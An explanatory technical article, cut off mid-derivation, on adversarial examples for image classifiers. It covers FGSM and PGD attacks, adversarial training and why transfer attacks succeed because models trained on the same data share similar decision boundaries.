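# Adversarial training against transfer attacks, and why defended classifiers still share decision boundaries

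## Adversarial examples, transfer attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Usually the input is a photograph, and a change that people can hardly see makes an image classifier name the wrong object. Adversarial examples often transfer, which means that an example computed to mislead one model also misleads other models built for the same task. An attacker can therefore compute examples on their own model and use them against a system whose parameters they have never seen. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. How well it works against transferred examples depends on where it puts the model's decision boundaries, which are the borders between its answers, and on whether other models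 have their boundaries in the same places.

### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the classifier assigns little probability to the correct label $y$ and near zero when it assigns that label almost all the probability. A standard model is one trained only on clean data until the average loss is small.

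A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its predicted class changes. An image of 784 pixels is a point in 784-dimensional space, and the boundary is a surface in that space. Training fixes the predictions at the data points, but the shape of the surface between and around them depends on the model and the training procedure.

An adversarial example for a correctly classified input $x$ is a point $x' = x + \delta$ with $f(x') \neq y$ and $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The changes a budget allows depend on the norm. The ℓ∞ norm of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of $\delta$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four of its 255 brightness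 steps. If they all change by four steps, the ℓ2 norm of $\delta$ is about 6.1, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 budget of 6.1 allows that faint change, but it also allows an attacker to switch 37 values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

Very small perturbations can change a classifier's answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, labelled a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. They explained this with a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no input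 changes by more than $\varepsilon$, and images have many inputs.

Researchers keep changes to an image small so that they can reuse the original's label when scoring a classifier, because human labelling is slow. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls the resulting contest a toy game that is good for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security problems.

### Two ways to compute an adversarial example

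The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the 2014 paper, treats the loss as a straight slope near $x$:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The gradient here measures how the loss responds to each pixel, whereas ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is largest when every entry equals $\varepsilon$ with the sign of the gradient. That gives the attack:

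$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same linear approximation of the loss gives a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient instead of its sign. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

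For logistic regression the FGSM answer is exact. In a deep network the slope can change between $x$ and $x'$, and a single jump may then land in a poor spot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures the slope again after each of several small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is usually smaller than $\varepsilon$. If a step leaves the permitted region, the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this only requires clipping any pixel that has moved too far. Most versions start at a random point inside the region. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses 10 steps of 2/255 for its stronger PGD setting. An attack of $K$ steps requires $K$ forward and backward passes, which must run one after another because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

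### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation of an input that causes the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep even this loss low. If the maximum loss for an input is small enough, no permitted perturbation of that input changes the classifier's answer.

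Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with an attack such as FGSM or PGD. FGSM solves a linearised version of the problem in one step, while PGD runs gradient ascent on the actual loss. Each returns a single perturbation whose loss is at most the true maximum, so a low loss on the training attack shows that the model is robust only if the attack comes close to that maximum. An attack can fall well short because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients no longer point to its adversarial examples even though those examples still exist.

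Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the inner maximum. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both standard and adversarially trained networks. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. This is good evidence that PGD approximates the inner maximum well, and there is no comparable evidence for a single FGSM step.

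An FGSM-trained model learns from adversarial examples made with one gradient step, while a PGD-trained model learns from examples made with several. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and FGSM images equally, and generated new FGSM images as the model changed. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet and reported that it made models robust to single-step attacks.

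Single-step training has stayed in use because it takes less computation than multi-step training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) reports that FGSM training takes twice as many backward passes as ordinary training, 2-step PGD three times as many and 3-step PGD four times as many. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reports that 7-step PGD training of one CIFAR-10 network takes about four days on a single GPU. In the experiments in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), one pass over the training data takes around 13 seconds with 3 PGD steps and around 110 seconds with 40.

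*Fast is better than free* (2020) found that FGSM training can match PGD training if each FGSM step begins at a random point within the budget, and it trained robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in minutes. The FGSM training of 2014 began each step at the clean image, so findings about one version of FGSM training may not hold for the other.

### How a transfer attack works

The attacker first obtains a surrogate, a model whose parameters they hold. It may be a public model for the same task, a model they train on data they have collected, or a model they train to imitate the target by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. Goodfellow remarks that attackers who train on their own data rely somewhat on luck, while imitation raises the success rate because the surrogate's decision boundary comes to follow the target's. The attacker then runs FGSM, PGD or a variant on the surrogate, using its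 gradients rather than the target's, and submits the resulting images to the target.

A white-box attack runs the same computation on the target itself and needs its parameters. Query-based attacks don't need the parameters, but they send the target many trial inputs and adjust the perturbation based on its outputs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides these into score-based attacks, which use the model's numerical outputs, and decision-based attacks, which use only the label. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) adopts the strict form of the transfer attack, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while computing the examples. Papers use "black box" for anything short of white-box access, so the amount of access it refers to varies considerably.

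The attack that works best on the surrogate does not always transfer best. The same review by Wang, Ge and colleagues reports results for examples computed on the network ResNet-50 at 16/255. On ResNet-50 itself, FGSM succeeded 49.2% of the time and iterative FGSM (PGD without the random start) 99.6%. On a different network, VGG-16, FGSM succeeded 54.6% of the time and the iterative version only 36.5%. Kurakin and colleagues saw the same pattern ten years earlier, probably because many small steps exploit details of the surrogate that other models do not share. Adding momentum, which averages the direction over successive steps, raised the iterative attack's success rate on VGG-16 to 57.9%. A low transfer success rate can therefore be due to the choice of attack as much as to the target's resistance.

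### Measuring transfer

The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial examples made on a surrogate that the target $f_t$ misclassifies:

$$T = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[f_t(x') \neq y\big]$$

Some papers instead report the target's accuracy on these examples, where a lower figure means stronger transfer. Both measures are for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder.

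A low transfer rate $T$ can mean that the surrogate and target have little in common, or that the target resists all attacks. To distinguish these cases, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, divide $T$ by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target, which gives a normalised transfer rate. Suppose transferred examples succeed 40% of the time against each of two targets, while white-box attacks always succeed against the first and succeed half the time against the second. The normalised rates are then 0.4 and 0.8, so the second target, though more robust, shares more of its remaining weaknesses with the surrogate.

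The same paper counts only inputs that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) had already done so, choosing 100 ImageNet pictures that all five of its networks classified correctly. Without this filter, an attack that does nothing can show a 30% "success rate" against a model that misclassifies 30% of clean images. The filter matters most for adversarially trained models, since the strongest defences tend to lower accuracy on clean images. For example, in the 2026 review of transfer attacks, the adversarially trained target misclassified 40.0% of FGSM examples, 39.7% of iterative FGSM examples and 40.6% of momentum examples, while the rates on VGG-16 ranged from 36.5% to 57.9%. Because the target's error rate barely changed between attacks, most of the images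 it got wrong were probably ones it would have misclassified anyway.

Many transfer studies use a perturbation budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that a perturbation this large may spoil the image for any model, whether or not the models share a weakness. They use 4/255 as their main setting.

### How researchers found transfer

Battista Biggio and colleagues published gradient-based attacks on classifiers in 2013. Later that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and reported their discovery that these examples transfer between networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation that would change a network's classification, and expected the result to be an accident of that one training run. To test this, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on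 each. Examples computed on a network trained on one half caused an error rate of 26.2% in a network with a different architecture trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network with the same architecture trained on the other half. Random noise of about the same strength caused an error rate under 3%.

Enlarging the perturbations from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1 raised the error rates to 98% and 43%, while noise of the same strength still caused error rates under 3%. The smallest successful perturbation only just crosses the surrogate's boundary. Pushing further in the same direction also carried the image across the other networks' boundaries.

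Goodfellow and colleagues reported the first transfer figures for an FGSM-trained model, again on MNIST. The model misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples computed on itself and 19.6% of those computed on the standard model. The standard model misclassified 40.9% of the examples computed on the FGSM-trained model. The normalised rate from the standard to the FGSM-trained model is about 1.1. A white-box attacker could also use the transferred examples, so a rate above 1 means that the white-box attack failed to find some adversarial examples. The gap is small, but it is an early hint of gradient masking.

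In 2016 transfer became a practical attack on systems run by other people. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the target classifier to label a small set of images (ten of each digit were enough for digit recognition) and trained a surrogate on those labels. They then created new images by shifting the old ones in the directions that changed the surrogate's output fastest, labelled these with the target as well, and repeated the cycle. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google, using 800 queries for each.

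That second paper also measured transfer between different kinds of model. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples computed on a logistic regression model. Examples from other kinds of model misled the neural network far less often, at most about 12% of the time. The rate was at least 49% between neural networks trained on separate fifths of the data. On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found 61% to 95% transfer between different networks, but only with perturbations averaging about 23 brightness steps per pixel. Examples with perturbations averaging below 2 steps misled the network they were computed on but transferred poorly.

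### The argument from shared boundaries

Papernot, Jha and colleagues gave the reason for their success in half a sentence: "both models have similar decision boundaries". Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, made that remark into a claim they could measure. The argument runs in three steps:

1. Two models learn the same task from the same data, or from separate samples of the same kind of data.
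2. Their decision boundaries end up close together around that data.
3. A perturbation that carries an input well past one boundary carries it past the other as well, so the models share adversarial examples.

If two classifiers have close decision boundaries, it follows almost by definition that they share adversarial examples. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) holds that transfer depends only on where an example lies relative to the boundaries of the surrogate and the target. Evidence is needed to show how close the boundaries are compared with the size of the perturbation, and whether the shared data brings them together.

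The argument implies that adversarial training stops transferred examples only if it moves the decision boundary far enough. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that it hardly moves the boundary, but they were considering the FGSM training of 2014. PGD training approximates the inner maximum far better, and its effect on the boundary needs to be measured separately.

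## How close the decision boundaries of two models lie

A gap between two models' decision boundaries protects the target only if it is wider than the distance the attacker's perturbation goes past the surrogate's boundary. Tramèr and colleagues were the first to measure that gap. They measured it along straight lines that start at a test input, because mapping the whole boundary in 784 dimensions is infeasible.

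### Distances along a line

For an input $x$ and a second point $x'$, the unit vector $d = (x'-x)/\|x'-x\|_2$ gives the direction from one to the other. The minimum distance is how far $x$ must move in that direction before a model $f$ changes its answer:

$$\mathrm{MinDist}_d(f, x) = \min\{\,t > 0 : f(x + t\,d) \neq f(x)\,\}$$

The inter-boundary distance is the difference between two models' minimum distances from the same input in the same direction:

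$$\mathrm{InterDist}_d(f_1, f_2, x) = \big|\,\mathrm{MinDist}_d(f_1, x) - \mathrm{MinDist}_d(f_2, x)\,\big|$$

Tramèr and colleagues chose the second point $x'$ in three ways:

- **Towards another class:** $x'$ is the nearest test input with a different label.
- **Adversarial:** $x'$ is an adversarial example computed from $x$ on the surrogate $f_1$.
- **Random:** $x'$ is a random point of the input space that $f_1$ puts in a different class from $x$.

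Most of the adversarial directions were computed with the ℓ2 version of FGSM. The search then moved along each direction in steps of 0.05 until the model's prediction changed. Only the adversarial direction bears directly on transfer attacks. The other two directions show whether the models also agree about where a class ends along directions not chosen by an attack.

The inter-boundary distance does not show which model's boundary is closer to the input. If the target's is closer, every example on that line that crosses the surrogate's boundary has already crossed the target's. The minimum distance also measures only how far away the first crossing is, and a long step could in principle pass through a wrong class and back into the correct one.

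### Measurements on digits and Android apps

Tramèr and colleagues trained three kinds of model: logistic regression, a fully connected neural network, and a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by the widest margin it can. They used MNIST and DREBIN, a collection of malicious and harmless Android apps. Their version of DREBIN describes each app with 1,000 yes-or-no features.

The minimum distance from an input to the decision boundary was smallest in the adversarial direction, larger towards another class and largest in a random direction, which fits the observation that random noise rarely misleads a classifier. For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the surrogate's boundary. For example, in the direction of another class, logistic regression's boundary was on average about 4 units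 from the digit, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 unit from logistic regression's. The pattern also held on DREBIN, and on MNIST with distances measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

The SVM was an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it served as the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which trains a separate classifier for each digit against all the others and so gives the attacker a different optimisation problem. The DREBIN distances also need careful interpretation, because they are measured along lines that pass through fractional values, such as 0.4 of a feature. The distances describe the models' boundaries well enough, but no attacker could build most of the apps on those lines.

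### The overshoot calculation

For two undefended neural networks on MNIST, the average minimum distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64 and the average inter-boundary distance was 0.32. The distance to the target's boundary cannot exceed the sum of the two, so on average it is at most

$$1.64 + 0.32 = 1.96$$

A perturbation of length 5, the attack's full budget, passes the surrogate's boundary by 3.36 on average, more than ten times the gap between the two models' boundaries. The gap was wider for an FGSM-trained target, but still smaller than this margin.

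The calculation fits the first transfer results. Transfer rose sharply when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their smallest MNIST perturbations from an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 to 2.8. Tramèr and colleagues saw a similar pattern with an attack that searches only the region around $x$ where the surrogate is exactly linear. This attack can find smaller perturbations than a gradient step can, but only 17% of them transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient step.

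*FlyHack* (2026), a study of a vision model based on the wiring of the fly's visual system, reports similar evidence from a small test of attacks between ordinary convolutional networks with different random seeds. Between networks of the same size, perturbations just large enough to mislead the surrogate transferred in 7 of 24 trials, and perturbations with a fixed budget transferred in 12 of 24. The sample is too small to be strong evidence by itself.

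An ℓ2 change of 5 is large for a digit. It could shift each of the 784 pixels by about 0.18, or 46 of the 255 brightness steps, or turn 25 pixels from black to white. People can probably still read most of the digits. Tramèr and colleagues describe the labels as self-evident after a change of 4, although a faint "ghost" of another digit appears in some images. Classifiers are much less robust. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) moved each test digit in the direction of a standard network's nearest boundary. The network's accuracy fell from 98.59% on clean digits to 1.77% at a distance of 2 and to zero at a distance of 4.

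The overshoot calculation therefore depends heavily on the budget of 5. With a budget of 1.8, the average perturbation would cross the surrogate's boundary but could stop short of the target's, even though the distance between the boundaries would be unchanged.

### What the averages hide

Both 1.64 and 0.32 are averages over the test set. The gap could be about 0.32 at every digit, or it could be almost zero at nine digits out of ten and about 3 at the rest, where many perturbations of length 5 might fail.

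*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* uses adversarial examples that barely cross the surrogate's boundary to show how much the gap between models' boundaries varies. The experiment used one convolutional network as the surrogate and 100 others as targets, all trained on MNIST and differing only in their random starting weights. For each of 1,000 digits, the attack moved along the surrogate's boundary to compute 100 such examples. On average, an example misled 8% of the targets. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, with 100 photographs and VGG-19 networks, the average was 36%.

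If the target's boundary were equally likely to be nearer or farther than the surrogate's, about half of these examples would transfer. The rates are lower probably because an attack searches for a direction in which the surrogate's boundary is unusually near, and there is no particular reason for another network's boundary to be as near in that direction. The target's boundary therefore tends to lie a little farther out, and the attacker has to go somewhat past the surrogate's boundary to reach it.

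Whether an example transferred depended mostly on the image it came from. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the transfer rate was 0.02 among examples made from the same image and 0.18 among all examples. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.19 and 0.45. A very small number of MNIST images produced examples that misled at least 80% of the target models, while most produced examples that misled few or none.

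The MNIST examples were far more successful against random forests, which combine many decision trees, with a success rate of 74%. This is probably because a random forest's boundaries lie very close to the images, so almost any perturbation moves an image across one. A random forest's boundaries are unlikely to resemble a convolutional network's more closely than another convolutional network's do.

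*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* concludes that transfer is a poor tool for attackers who cannot risk a failure, because they cannot predict whether a given example will work. This conclusion is convincing for examples that barely cross the surrogate's boundary. An attacker who can use a larger perturbation has better odds, but the experiments did not test how much better.

### How many directions two models share

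Each distance above is measured along a single adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many directions at right angles to one another lead from an image to an adversarial example. With more such directions, the region of adversarial examples around the image is larger, and two models' regions are more likely to overlap.

Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ be the gradient of the loss at $x$, and suppose that the classifier makes a mistake once the loss has risen by $\gamma$. In the linear approximation behind FGSM, a perturbation $r$ raises the loss by $g \cdot r$. The task is to find as many mutually orthogonal perturbations as possible, each with a length of at most $\varepsilon$ and each satisfying $g \cdot r \ge \gamma$. Writing each perturbation as $r_i = \varepsilon u_i$, where $u_i$ is a unit vector, turns the condition into

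$$g \cdot u_i \ge \alpha \|g\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon \|g\|}$$

The budget allows the loss to increase by at most $\varepsilon\|g\|$, so $\alpha$ is the fraction of that maximum that each perturbation has to achieve. Tramèr and colleagues print the reciprocal of $\alpha$, which looks like a mistake. The reciprocal is greater than 1 whenever the budget is more than sufficient, and no unit vector could then meet the condition.

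By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared inner products of $g$ with $k$ orthogonal unit vectors add up to at most $\|g\|^2$. Each is at least $\alpha^2\|g\|^2$, so

$$k\,\alpha^2\|g\|^2 \le \|g\|^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \le \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor$$

The number of directions also cannot exceed the number of pixels. Within that limit, the attacker can reach the bound by choosing $k$ orthogonal axes and rotating them until the gradient $g$ lies along their diagonal. Each axis's inner product with $g$ is then $\|g\|/\sqrt{k}$, which is at least $\alpha\|g\|$.

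Since $1/\alpha^2 = (\varepsilon\|g\|/\gamma)^2$, doubling the budget $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of directions. If the boundary lies at a distance $m$ along the gradient, then $\gamma = m\|g\|$ and the number of directions is $\lfloor(\varepsilon/m)^2\rfloor$, which depends on the same ratio of budget to distance as the overshoot calculation. For example, a budget of 5 and a distance of 1.64 give nine directions.

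Tramèr and colleagues found more than that. The table gives their averages per input.

| Surrogate and target | Budget | Directions that mislead the surrogate | Of these, directions that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks, MNIST | ℓ2 length of 5 | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional networks, MNIST | ℓ2 length of 5 | 15.18 | 2.24 |
| Fully connected networks, DREBIN | 10 changed features | 42 | 22 |

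The figure of nine directions comes from an average distance. Because the count grows with the square of $\varepsilon/m$, a few images very close to a boundary can raise the mean count substantially. The most vulnerable digits had over 200 directions. The loss of a real network is also not linear over a distance of 5.

The fully connected networks shared more than half of their directions on both tasks, but the convolutional networks shared only about 15%. Mixtures of the directions transferred better than single directions, probably because a mixture can point much closer to the gradient than any one direction does. Random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the directions span misled the fully connected target 89% of the time and the convolutional target 63%.

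Paiton and colleagues found a fault in the MNIST counts. Tramèr and colleagues clipped every pixel to its valid range before giving the image to the network, which changes the direction of a perturbation. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and clipping removes any change that would darken them further, so two orthogonal perturbations may overlap after clipping. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 digits, no pair of directions was still exactly orthogonal. The MNIST figures in the table are therefore probably too high. The DREBIN figures do not have this problem because each direction there changes a separate group of features.

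Paiton and colleagues then ran a search that kept the directions orthogonal and the pixels valid throughout. With no fixed limit on how far a digit could be moved, it found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the 500 digits they tested. Short moves in some of these directions were enough to cause errors. For example, moving the digits by 4 units in the fifth direction reduced the standard network's accuracy to about 15%. On CIFAR-10, the search reached its limit of 50 directions for all 100 photographs. Adversarial examples therefore fill a space of many dimensions around an image, though on MNIST this space probably has fewer dimensions than the 2017 figures suggest. Paiton and colleagues searched each network separately, so their counts do not show how many strictly orthogonal directions two networks share.

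### Whether networks reproduce the same decision regions

Another way to compare two networks is to look at whole regions of the input space instead of single lines. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, drew a plane through three random CIFAR-10 training images and recorded the class that each network assigned to 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points on which two networks agree, averaged over 500 planes:

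$$R(f_1, f_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\{z \in S : f_1(z) = f_2(z)\}|}{|S|}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of points on one plane. ResNet-18 networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent from different random starts agreed on 83.74% of points. Agreement was 80.92% for VGG-19 (also convolutional), 75.13% for a vision transformer, and 66.51% for MLP-Mixer (without the usual convolutional layers). Accuracy does not explain the order, since MLP-Mixer classified 82% of test images correctly and the vision transformer only 75%.

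The convolutional designs also had similar decision regions. Those of vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and fully connected networks differed from them and from each other. Among convolutional networks, wider ones tended to be more reproducible. Reproducibility also depended on the training method. ResNet-18 scored 79.81% with the optimiser Adam and 87.22% with sharpness-aware minimization, which is designed to find parameters whose close neighbours also have a low loss.

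Somepalli and colleagues found that agreement broke down in networks just large enough to fit their training data, especially when they mislabeled 20% of the training images. The decision regions then split into many small fragments that changed from one training run to the next. Much wider networks fitted the same faulty labels with smooth regions that stayed largely the same across runs.

Somepalli and colleagues also used distillation, which trains a network to imitate the outputs of another, its teacher. In almost every combination, distillation made the network's regions more similar to its teacher's than ordinary training from the same starting weights did. This supports Goodfellow's point that attackers do better with a surrogate that imitates the target.

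These scores describe the class regions at a much coarser scale than attacks use. The planes span the distance between photographs, whereas Paiton and colleagues could mislead a standard CIFAR-10 network on nearly every photograph with an ℓ2 change of 0.25. Two networks could agree on most of a plane and still have boundaries more than 0.25 apart. The planes also run between ordinary images rather than in adversarial directions, so they most resemble the measurements that Tramèr and colleagues made in the direction of another class.

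Paiton and colleagues studied boundaries nearer to the images, using MNIST networks trained from five random seeds. The distance from a given digit to the boundary varied less between seeds than the distance for a given seed varied between digits. This agrees with the finding that some images are much easier to attack than others. It does not show that the boundaries coincide, because two networks can each have a boundary 1.6 units from the same digit but in quite different directions.

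*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that two networks trained on the same data can also frequently give very different predictions for a typical test example. Companies call this churn when replacing a model changes many predictions without making them more accurate. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared separate groups of training solutions and found that, when networks do not fit the data perfectly, the groups share only a fraction of their correct predictions. It suggests that many data points can change class with hardly any effect on the loss.

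Such points probably lie close to a boundary, where a slight shift between training runs is enough to change the predicted class. Two models can often disagree on these points while attacks still transfer between them at high rates. A boundary shift of 0.32 changes the predicted class of any digit that the boundary passes over, but it rarely restores the correct class of a digit that an attacker has pushed 3 units beyond the boundary.

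## Why training on the same data produces similar boundaries

Models trained on the same data for the same task tend to learn the same patterns, and those patterns determine where their decision boundaries lie. The effect is easiest to see in linear classifiers, where a short formula gives the share of an attack on one model that transfers to another.

### Two linear classifiers

A linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$ predicts the sign of $w^\top x + b$. Its margin on an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ is $y(w^\top x + b)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. An attacker tries to push the margin below zero.

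Suppose the surrogate has weights $w_1$ and the target has weights $w_2$. An FGSM step against the surrogate moves the input to $x' = x - \varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_1)$, which lowers the target's margin by

$$\varepsilon\, w_2^\top \mathrm{sign}(w_1)$$

A white-box step would lower it by $\varepsilon\|w_2\|_1$, where $\|w_2\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The transferred step lowers it by nearly as much if the two models' weights have the same sign on most inputs, especially those where the target's weights are largest in absolute value.

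For example, suppose the source model has weights $w_1 = (2, -1, 1, -2)$, the target has weights $w_2 = (1, -2, 2, 1)$, and the budget is 0.1. The signs of $w_1$ are $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, so the transferred step lowers the target's margin by $0.1 \times (1 + 2 + 2 - 1) = 0.4$. The white-box step lowers it by 0.6. If the target's margin on the clean input was 0.3, both attacks succeed, but if it was 0.5, only the white-box attack does. The transferred step would not change the margin of a target with weights $(1, 2, 2, 1)$, because the four changes cancel out.

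Images have so many pixels that even weak agreement between the surrogate's and target's weights helps the attacker. If all the target's weights have the same size and their signs match the surrogate's on 60% of the pixels, the transferred step has 20% of the white-box effect. The attacker can make up for this with a perturbation budget five times as large as the white-box attack needs.

The formula contains only the weights, so the data affect it only through the weights they produce. Goodfellow shows that two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s learned similar weights.

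### The direction between the class averages

One reason for this alignment is that the two classes have different average images. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average inputs of the two classes, and let $\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ be half the difference. If the classes are equally common, the average margin of any linear classifier is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y(w^\top x + b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(w^\top \mu_+ + b) - \tfrac{1}{2}(w^\top \mu_- + b) = w^\top \delta$$

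Moving every input by $\delta$ towards the other class lowers its margin by $w^\top\delta$, so the average margin drops to zero. This works for every linear classifier with a positive average margin. The attacker needs only the class averages, not a surrogate. The shift is small if those averages are close together.

Tramèr and colleagues extended this idea to classifiers of the form $f(x) = w^\top\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ turns the input into a list of features. In a neural network, $\phi$ is everything except the last layer. Their attack shifts the input by $r = -\varepsilon y\,\hat\delta$, where the hat means that the vector has length 1. Let $\delta_\phi$ be half the difference between the class averages after $\phi$. The shift then changes the features by

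$$\phi(x + r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp}$$

where $\delta_\phi^\perp$ is at right angles to $\delta_\phi$ and has the same length. The theorem has two conditions:

- **Alignment:** $\Delta = \hat w^\top \hat\delta_\phi$, the cosine of the angle between the last layer's weights and the difference in class averages, is much larger than the classifier's error rate.
- **Preserved direction:** $\mathbb{E}[-y\alpha] \ge 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}|\beta|$. On average, the shift must carry the features far enough towards the other class to outweigh any sideways movement.

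If both conditions hold, the classifier misclassifies some of the shifted inputs. For a linear classifier, $\phi$ leaves the input unchanged, $\beta$ is zero, and the preserved-direction condition becomes $\varepsilon \ge \|\delta\|$, which matches the calculation above.

The proof appears to contain a mistake. It bounds the weights' component along $\delta_\phi^\perp$ by $1 - \Delta$, but by Pythagoras's theorem the component can be as large as $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}$. Correcting this changes the factor in front of $\mathbb{E}|\beta|$ to $\sqrt{1-\Delta^2}/\Delta$, which raises it from 0.96 to 1.69 for the quadratic model below. Linear models are unaffected, but the quadratic and dense models would need to be rechecked against the stricter condition.

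The measured accuracies do not depend on the proof. Tramèr and colleagues trained four models to tell 3s from 7s and shifted the test digits by an ℓ2 length of 4:

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Alignment Δ | Direction preserved, by the original condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Dense network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
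| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The linear model and the dense network did worse than guessing, which would give about 50%. The convolutional network held up best even though its last layer was the most closely aligned with the class averages. Its earlier layers did not turn the shift in the image into a matching shift in the features.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that every linear or quadratic model without positive alignment had low accuracy on this task, so a model could not avoid the weakness by reweighting the features without losing accuracy. On all ten digits, a similar attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 reduced accuracy to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. On the Android apps in DREBIN, changing an average of fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features reduced the linear model's accuracy to 65% and the dense network's to 72%.

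These attacks did not use any model's gradient, so they are good evidence that the data themselves create a shared weakness. They do not explain all transfer, because the convolutional network still classified three quarters of the shifted digits correctly.

### A direction shared by all linear separators

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved a stronger result for linear classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. One of these is the linear SVM, which has the widest margin. Its weights $w^*$ are a combination of the training points, $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, with $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. Any other classifier that fits the data has some smallest margin $\gamma > 0$, so

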